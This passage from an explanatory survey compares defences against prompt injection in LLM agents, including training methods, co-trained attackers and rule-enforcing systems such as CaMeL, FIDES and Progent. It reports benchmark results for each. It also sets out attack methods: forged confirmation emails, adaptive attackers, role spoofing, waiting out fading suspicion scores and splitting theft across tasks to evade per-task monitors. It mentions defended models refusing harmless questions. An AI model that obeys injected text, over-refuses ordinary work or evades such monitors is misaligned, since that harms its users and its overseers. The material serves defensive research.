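In Meta-SecAlign, an improved version, the preferred answer is the original model's response without the injection. The training therefore pushes the model to respond to a corrupted observation as it would to a clean one, much like the smoothness penalty for robots. SecOPD, another method that *PIPETTE* (2026) describes, is even closer to that penalty, since the agent learns to imitate a teacher model that sees the clean observation. The drawback is also similar, because the added text sometimes contains information that *should* change the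 response.

The original SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction can be the user's own request. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way had an attack success rate of 0%, but it sometimes returned an empty answer and completed only 15.5% of tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model.

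Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues then moved about half of the injections to the beginning. Task completion rose to 84.5%, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. Across eight measures of usefulness, the largest loss was 2.7 percentage points. Task completion was far higher than the undefended model's, which is odd for a defence. When GPT-5 wrote the training answers instead, completion was only 57.7%, so the gain seems to depend on details of the training data that have little to do with attacks.

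*DefenseComposer* (2026) tested the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model on its own AgentDojo setup. The model completed 5% of the harmless tasks, and no attack succeeded. The undefended Llama model got the same results, so the test provides no evidence that the training helped or did harm.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later applied this kind of preference training to a ranking with more than four levels.

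### Recognising an attack or knowing the source

A model can resist an injection by recognizing text that looks like an attack, or by using provenance, the record of who or what the text came from. Either method will give a low attack success rate on familiar attacks. But a model that relies on appearance may miss an attack that looks new and may reject harmless text that looks like a familiar attack.

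In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found clear signs that models trained against attacks rely on how text looks. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 with StruQ training refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the undefended model. With the original SecAlign, it refused 3.5% and 34%. Adding a single word common in attacks also increased needless refusals by up to 50%.

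*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates ignoring injected text from processing it as data. In one case, the user wants a list of every university in a document, and someone has inserted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. If the model answers "California", it has executed the injected question. If it adds Stanford to the list, it has processed the question as data, which is what the user asked for. If it leaves Stanford out, it has ignored the text. An ordinary attack success rate counts the last two outcomes as equally good.

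| Model | Executed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| The same model with SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can both answer the question and process it, or do something else.) SecAlign almost eliminated execution and made correct processing more common, but the model also ignored far more text that the task needed. Hermon and colleagues reduced this problem by further training the smaller SecAlign model to prefer processing to ignoring, and ignoring to executing. On document editing, which was not part of that training, the share of ignored text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while execution stayed at about 1%.

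They also work out when a system should drop a suspicious passage. If α is the probability that the passage is an attack, dropping it is better when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing genuine text and C_sec is the cost of a successful attack. Suppose a stolen payment costs the company 99 times as much as an ignored supplier. The threshold is then 1%. In the earlier example, 2 of 100 emails about new bank details came from thieves, so an assistant that couldn't tell them apart would have to ignore all 100. Asking the user is usually a better option, but the formula allows only for processing or dropping the text.

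Other tests change one thing at a time. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) keeps the wording around an attack but replaces the injected instruction with harmless news. A detector that flags both versions has learned to detect the surrounding wording. To test whether a model uses provenance, one could instead keep a request's wording the same and move it from the user's message to an email. A model that uses provenance should act on the request only when it appears in the user's message.

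Checking that a model labels sources correctly in ordinary conversations isn't enough, because the model may not be using the role tags. When Ye and colleagues removed all the tags from a conversation, the model still represented the roles correctly, apparently from the writing style alone.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) found that asking a model where a passage came from is also unreliable. In its tests, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B always wrongly denied that injected passages came from a tool. When the attacker also planted text meant to influence the answer, Gemma gave the correct source every time and Qwen did so 75% of the time. But probes of the models' internal activations still showed the original confusion in every case, so the correct answers were not evidence that the models had kept track of the source.

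### Training the attacker as well

Co-training is closest to the training method used for robots, because the attacker and the agent both learn. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. In each round, the attacker gets a goal and one place to write, such as a search result. It can practise on the agent before submitting its attack. The attacker earns reward if the final attack is valid and succeeds, and the agent earns reward for resisting it and finishing the original task.

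In smaller experiments, agents that faced a learning attacker became more robust than agents that faced a fixed one. When the attacker trained against a single agent, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many agents pushed it to look for each agent's weaknesses.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a simulation of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, those attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6's resistance to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1, although it may have learned to recognise the style of such text rather than its source. On the strongest attacks and the kinds of task held back from training, robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". Their main text gives no figures for any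 loss of ordinary usefulness.

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured that drawback and separated the effects of different kinds of training. Their attacker can inject prompts several times during one task and adjust to what the agent does. The agent, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, scores 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 if the attack succeeds.

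A large enough expected reward can outweigh this fixed penalty, but not the limit in a CMDP. If an attempt at a task ends in either safe completion or a successful attack, it scores better on average than giving up if the chance of a successful attack is below 60%, whereas the invoice assistant's threshold was 1%.

Adaptive attacks succeeded 41.3% of the time against the original model. Training on fixed attacks reduced this only to 31.0%, and co-training reduced it to 25.8%. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues then had the trained attackers attack two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models completed the task safely, and trained the agent to imitate those runs. The attack success rate fell to 0.2%. Without an attack, the agent completed 80.5% of tasks, slightly more than the original model's 77.9%.

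A separate comparison shows that the co-training still mattered. The table gives success rates for adaptive attacks after the imitation stage.

| Starting model | Imitated runs under fixed attacks | Imitated runs under trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained | 9.0% | 0.25% |

The results were much weaker on AgentLAB, an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks. Attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time against the original model, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after the imitation stage. Imitation made little difference here, although it had almost eliminated successful attacks in the team's own test. The cause is uncertain because both the tasks and the attacker differed. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues warn that their attacker and agent share a base model, and that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses theirs missed.

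Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, tested this more directly with a small web agent trained on simulated websites. They rewarded the attacker only when it turned a successful run into a failure, so the agent's own mistakes earned it nothing. When the attacker was Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that took no part in training, the agent's task completion rose from 23.0% to 30.7%, which still left more than two-thirds of its tasks failed. Completion without an attack also rose, from 74.9% to 81.3%, so some of the gain may come from the agent getting better at the tasks in general.

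### Why the guarantee does not carry over

For robots, the guarantee requires training against the true worst attacker within a known set of false readings, but training on text can cover only a sample of the emails someone might write. Suppose the trained assistant resists 10,000 new emails from an attacker model. That test would probably not include an email that fools the assistant but that the attacker model writes only once in a million tries, and a thief who finds that email can send it every time.

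The sample may also leave out whole categories of attack. SecAlign's simulated attacks are all instructions, so none resemble the false confirmation. An attacker that learns can discover such attacks if its rewards allow it. GPT-Red persuaded an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to $0.50 by falsely claiming to be a trusted administrator.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) gives a theorem for co-training in chat safety, which it treats as a game where the attacker loses exactly what the defender gains. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so at a Nash equilibrium no prompt can push its expected score below zero. The paper acknowledges that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover CoER, where the agent can lose reward by failing a task without the attacker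 gaining anything. For the invoice assistant, the equivalent of refusing is asking the user about every payment, so an assistant could meet this kind of guarantee without saving the user any work.

### What the training is worth

Automated attackers have broken several defences that looked strong against fixed attacks. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, found that models with instruction-hierarchy or Meta-SecAlign training resisted nearly all fixed attacks, but trained attackers succeeded against them 72% to 99% of the time. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, tested eight defences on 13 benchmarks and found none that resisted adaptive attacks while staying useful. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

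Still, training may make a model much harder to break, even if a determined attacker can succeed. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini, with cash bounties for success, and let them revise their attacks. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the instruction-hierarchy training and 11.7% after it, even though they made more attempts per task (52 on average, up from 33). When a second copy of the model checked each response, the success rate fell to 7.1%. The tasks involved rules such as keeping a password secret and did not involve reading email, so the rates for an invoice assistant could be quite different.

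The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, so an attacker would need about 250 attempts for each success instead of 67. This matters little if failed emails have no consequences for a thief, but it matters more if they can expose the thief. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of leading the company to block the sender, and attempts are independent. The thief then has about a 23% chance of succeeding before the company blocks them with the original model, and 7% with the trained one. A thief who can practise on a private copy of the assistant avoids most of this risk, because the company sees only the email that worked.

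## Can rules be enforced whatever the agent reads?

Training makes the invoice assistant less likely to make a forbidden payment, but the company can also make that payment impossible by having an ordinary program check every tool call before it runs. In this approach, called outside enforcement, a mechanism separate from the model permits or blocks actions by fixed rules. Pant and colleagues exclude such systems from their theorem about models that confuse instructions with data, because the model's confusion no longer determines whether a payment goes through.

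### An argument that needs no assumption about text

Let c(s, a) be the cost of action a in the true state s. Suppose the program runs an action only if c(s, a) = 0, and otherwise returns an error message, which costs nothing. Every step then costs zero, so

V_c(π∘ν) = E[0 + γ·0 + γ²·0 + …] = 0

for every policy π and every adversary ν. The proof uses no perturbation set, no distance between emails and no limit on how sharply the policy reacts. It holds even if the attacker writes every word that the model reads.

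The argument instead depends on every action passing through the program, and on the program having correct information about whatever determines whether an action breaks the rule. For the £500 rule, that means the size of the payment and whether the user has confirmed it. If the program looked for confirmations in the inbox, a forged email would fool it too.

Suppose the payment tool accepts confirmations only from the user's chat window. When the user approves a payment there, the software records the invoice, amount and account, and the tool can use each record only once. In SA-MDP terms, the perturbation set for this one fact contains only its true value. The false confirmation may still convince the assistant, which ordered the £2,000 payment with probability 0.3 in the earlier example. But the tool finds no matching record and refuses the payment, so the expected cost is 0 instead of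 0.3.

If the tool responds to a rejected order by asking the user, then trying to pay at once and asking first both earn 0.6, the probability that the user confirms that day. This is slightly less than the optimal policy's 0.64 with κ = 0.1, but much more than the roughly 0.15 that a robust assistant could earn when it had to judge confirmations by their text. There are also no tempting policies, because no policy can earn extra reward by breaking the rule.

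### When blocking one action comes too late

Checking each action separately is enough for the £500 rule because the assistant can always wait. Other rules require looking ahead. Suppose an account must never fall below £800. It holds £1,000, and a direct debit that the assistant can't stop will take £150 tomorrow. If the assistant pays a £100 bill today, the balance falls to £900, which the rule allows. Tomorrow the debit will reduce it to £750, which breaks the rule.

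Control theory and constrained reinforcement learning deal with this using a safety filter, which Pandya and colleagues adapt to language model agents. They define a margin ℓ(s), here the balance minus £800, and give each state the value

V(s) = max over π of [min over t of ℓ(sₜ)]

V(s) is the smallest margin the account will ever have if the agent does everything it can to stay safe. The filter consists of a monitor, which calculates the same quantity for the action the agent proposes, and a fallback policy, which takes over when the result is too low. In the example, the £100 payment scores −£50 and waiting scores +£50, so the filter makes the agent wait. If V(s) is already negative, no filter can keep the margin from going negative.

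The zero-cost argument is the simplest case of this, with an exact monitor and an error message as the fallback. Pandya and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train an approximate monitor and a fallback policy together. In simulated driving, online commerce and driving advice, they found that the monitor recognised danger more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels, without reducing task performance.

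However, their filter relies on the agent's own text-based picture of the world, so a forged email could mislead both the agent and the filter. They mention a stricter version in which every state consistent with that picture must be safe, which resembles Sun and Zheng's list of possible states. When an attacker can write any email, the list may be so long that the filter allows few actions.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates from recorded runs how likely an agent is to stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In household tasks, one version reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the unmonitored agent's task completion. A stricter version reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The probability estimates are not worst-case bounds, because an attacker can change how often each event happens.

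### Planning before reading

Several designs for language model agents try to stop untrusted text from choosing the actions at all. CaMeL, a 2025 design whose lead author also led AgentDojo, works roughly like this:

1. A language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a plan in the form of a program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details from emails or files when the plan needs them.
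3. An interpreter runs the plan. It records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against fixed rules.

If the user asks the assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice, the plan might be to find the invoice, read the amount and pay it to the account on file. An email with instructions to send £400 to a stranger can't add a step to this plan. The guarantee depends on the interpreter, the rules, the recorded origins and the user's request, which might contain text the user pasted from elsewhere.

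*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it was meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens, and developers must rebuild an existing agent to use it. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways private information can still leak. In one, the attacker triggers an error and learns something from the fact that it occurred.

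### Labels that follow the data

A plan written in advance doesn't suit a task whose next step depends on an email's contents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes but tracks what has influenced it.

FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one marking it as trusted or untrusted and the other listing who may read it. Text made from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read every source may read it. Since nobody can tell exactly which words influenced a model's output, FIDES gives that output the combined labels of everything in the context. One untrusted email in the context therefore makes all the model's later orders untrusted, and a rule that payments need a trusted order blocks any payment the model then orders.

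To avoid blocking almost everything, FIDES hides untrusted text from the model that plans:

1. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a variable name.
2. The planning model can pass this variable to another tool without seeing what it contains.
3. If the task requires processing the text, a separate model without tools does so, and its answer goes into another variable.
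4. The planning model can open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's labels.
5. Before a tool call runs, a program checks the labels against the rules.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they had corrected the benchmark's misjudged cases by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its rules turned off, and none with the rules on. An ordinary agent with the same labels and rules also had none. The rules stopped the attacks, and hiding the text mainly helped the agent remain useful, as the task completion rates without an attack show:

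| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the lost tasks failed because GPT-4o had trouble with variables. With OpenAI's o1, completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. But many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to block.

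The result that no attack succeeded also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked every field that an AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, but a developer has no list of the fields that future attacks will use. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

The formal guarantee for private data, explicit secrecy, means that FIDES won't copy the data directly to somewhere the attacker can see. It doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent emails a supplier only when the account holds more than £10,000, the supplier learns something about the balance from receiving an email. Preventing such inferences would mean banning almost every outgoing message after the agent has used private data.

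FIDES can also make an exception for very short answers. A rule may let the planning model act on a yes or no taken from untrusted text, because there is no room in it for a command. Costa and colleagues think a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, which is reasonable for commands, but the false confirmation needs only one "yes". If the separate model read the forged email and answered that the user had confirmed, a rule that accepted this answer would allow the payment. The exception is therefore unsafe for any fact on which a rule depends. (The AgentDojo tests did not use it.)

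### Permission rules for each tool

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules, and blocks anything that no rule allows. The rules change during a task:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first set of rules.
2. After a tool returns some text, the model may propose a new set.
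3. A logic solver checks whether the new set would allow any tool call that the old one did not.
4. If it wouldn't, the change takes effect. If it would, the change needs approval from the user or from a setting the user has chosen.

Suppose the user asks the agent to do the tasks on Alice's to-do list, which include posting a summary of recent emails to Slack. Reading email and posting to Slack are new permissions, so they need approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent needs another new permission to do so, which the user can refuse.

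Writing A(P) for the set of tool calls that the rules P allow, the guarantee is

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

between one approval and the next. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It means that permissions can't grow unnoticed, but not that the first set was safe. A request to pay this week's invoices doesn't name any accounts. The first rules must therefore either allow payments to any account, including a thief's, or leave out payments and ask for approval once the agent has read the invoices.

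A developer can add fixed rules that the model can't override. One could block payments above £500 and send them to the user for a decision. This would enforce the invoice assistant's rule without relying on the model to judge any email.

Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining task completion, even though Shi and colleagues had it approve every new permission automatically. Attack success was 2.5% when the initial rules were left unchanged and zero when a person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of proposed changes needed approval. On a second benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining successful attacks involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones.

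*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee is only as good as its rules, and that malicious text in a tool result may lead the model to relax them. The solver detects any relaxation, but detection helps only if the approver refuses the change.

### Constraining the output while the model writes it

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, build the rules into text generation itself. Their system, CoDA, uses diffusion language models, which start from a noisy sequence and refine all of it repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. At each refinement:

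1. The model proposes probabilities for every position in the output.
2. A program finds the parts that a rule governs, such as the name of a tool or the recipient of a payment.
3. It removes the probability of tokens that don't fit any permitted value, and leaves the rest of the output alone.
4. The model continues from the corrected probabilities.

Suppose the model gives the recipients Eve, Alice and Bob probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rules permit only Alice and Bob. If each name were a single token, the corrected probabilities would be 0, 0.75 and 0.25. This is the closest distribution to the original, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those that exclude Eve. The attacker may still influence the choice between Alice and Bob.

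The guarantee requires sound rules and a program that recognises every part of the output they govern. A separate check on the finished tool call would still be useful, since it examines exactly what the software is about to run.

### Do these defences survive adaptive attacks?

Fixed attacks made several trained defences look much stronger than they were, and most of the published results for outside enforcement also come from fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues set out a protocol for adaptive tests in June 2026 and applied it to one system, Progent. The agent and the model that wrote the rules were both Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The adaptive attack tried to make the malicious action look like a necessary step that the user had already authorised, so that the model would add it to the rules. Each figure is an average over three runs:

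| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average task completion under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, so it was probably a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its politer wording made the agent less likely to obey. In banking, the success rate rose by 1.8 percentage points, which they describe as within one standard deviation, but the larger of the two standard deviations was 1.3. The numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion either way. The office results don't measure Progent's effect, because the undefended agent never obeyed the injections there.

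Task completion fell by about 40%, whereas Shi and colleagues found small losses with GPT-4o. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls. Part of the loss may have occurred because a weaker model wrote the rules.

Cardei and colleagues ran a stronger attack against CoDA, in which a search program rewrote each injection using feedback from a language model, with up to 100 attempts per scenario. When people had checked and revised the rules, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four settings, on either of two model families. On the main model, task completion stayed about the same in the office and workplace chat settings, improved in travel and fell moderately in banking.

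Attackers did better when language models wrote the rules without human checks, succeeding in around 10% of the banking scenarios but in none of the others. The models had seen only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and available rules, so no injection could have influenced what they wrote. Some of their rules were probably too loose. For a payment agent, the quality of the rules seems to matter more than exactly where the software enforces them.

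### Harm that breaks no rule

An attacker who can't make the agent break a rule can still look for a harmful action that the rules allow, such as the £400 payment to a thief. Shi and colleagues exclude these attacks from Progent's scope, including attempts to make an agent prefer the attacker's product among several valid ones. The most successful attack in StakeBench's shopping experiment resembled those attempts.

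The details of a permitted action can also come from the attacker. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to send the latest emails to a Slack contact. The user decides to send the message, but its contents come from strangers. This is harmless enough for a Slack message, but a payment usually takes its amount and account number from an invoice, so a forged invoice can redirect the money without changing the plan.

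The company could add a rule that payments may go only to accounts the user has approved. This would stop both the £400 payment and the forged account number. The agent would also have to ask the user every time a supplier changed banks, and in the earlier example 98 of 100 such questions were unnecessary.

These questions create another opening, because the attacker may influence what the user reads. Enforcing rules on tool calls doesn't stop an injected email from producing a misleading summary, and the CaMeL paper lists this as a non-goal. Suppose the assistant writes its own confirmation request and describes a thief's account as the supplier's new one. The user approves, the tool finds a valid record, and the payment still formally complies with the rule, which requires only a confirmation. It would be safer for the payment tool to write the request itself, showing the actual amount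 and account and whether the company has paid that account before. Users may still approve requests without reading them, especially if they see dozens a day.

The rule can also be wrong. Even if the program perfectly enforces a limit of £500 per payment, a thief can collect £2,000 in five payments of £400.

### Rules over many steps

A program that checks each payment separately can't enforce the earlier example's weekly limit of £1,000 on new suppliers. But if the payment tool stores the total for the week, it can reject the thief's third £400 payment, which would take the total to £1,200. The total is then part of the state, and the zero-cost argument applies again.

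This works only if the total carries over from one task to the next. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent safeguards generally start afresh with every task, while the agent's memory and unfinished work carry over. The paper proves that if an attack doesn't change the probability of anything a per-task monitor could see, the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however capable it is. Ordinary-looking payments of £400 in separate tasks could be an example, though a monitor with access to the payment history could detect the attack.

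Small failure rates also add up over many tasks. A defence that fails independently on 5% of tasks is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 tasks. A correct fixed rule has a failure rate of zero, which is a large advantage for an agent that runs all year.

Wu and colleagues show that if a defence relies on a suspicion score that carries over between tasks and slowly fades, an attacker can wait for the score to drop. A score that falls by 10% per task goes from 1 to below 0.1 after 22 tasks, however long the agent has been running. Their system, LoopHarness, stops the score from fading once the agent's work has broken any of certain checkable rules, such as one against reclassifying untrusted notes as trusted.

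They prove a limit on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions that doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Part of the limit comes from a fixed budget and needs no model. The rest covers actions that pass the fixed rules and that only a model can recognise as unauthorised. This part is inversely proportional to the model's chance of detecting them. In tests, attacks that spanned several tasks succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness, compared with between 88.4% and 97.6% against other defences. Without an attack, the agent completed 96.9% of its target tasks.

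The limit is above zero, so LoopHarness doesn't guarantee that the agent follows a hard rule. Storing the weekly total does guarantee this, because the company can state that rule exactly.

### Can a robust model be enough?

If models became good enough at resisting injections, companies might not need these enforcement mechanisms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that models are that good yet, although both train theirs heavily against injection.

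OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) discusses an agent that operates a web browser. It says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post describes deterministic guarantees as challenging and focuses mostly on finding new attacks automatically and training against them. It also advises users to give specific instructions and check confirmation requests carefully.

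That pessimism about guarantees makes more sense for a browser agent than for the invoice assistant, because a browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a program can't easily tell which click will send £2,000. Shi and colleagues say Progent doesn't yet cover agents that use graphical interfaces. A payment tool with a separate field for the amount is much easier to control.

By March 2026, OpenAI was giving more weight to limiting the damage. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds. The post also argues that recognising a well-written injection is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The false confirmation is a good example. One of OpenAI's safeguards detects when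 ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then either asks the user or blocks the transmission.

OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. A model that did so would still meet only a weaker standard than the £500 rule, since companies put spending limits on people too.

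Anthropic's position has developed similarly. In November 2025, it reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser 8.0% of the time with the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. It said that a 1% success rate still represents "meaningful risk" and that prompt injection was far from solved. But it said it aims for a future in which agents can do high-value tasks without significant injection risk.

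In May 2026, Anthropic described how it restricts the environments in which Claude runs. The aim is to set a "hard boundary" on what an agent can reach. If a password never enters the agent's environment, for example, no attack on the agent there can steal it. Willison (2026) welcomed the post because it is hard to know how far to trust such restrictions when companies don't document them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic prefers fixed limits to relying only on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards. Anthropic had also revised its designs after failures that used connections the rules allowed, so even well-resourced developers can get the rules wrong at first.

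The evidence that models can resist prompt injection has since improved. The Decoder reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, although attackers still succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's broader benchmark. If the 129 scenarios were independent samples of what the agent will face, attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. The test also can't rule out that a better attack would succeed. Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome still lists prompt injection as the biggest of the inherent risks of browsing with the agent.
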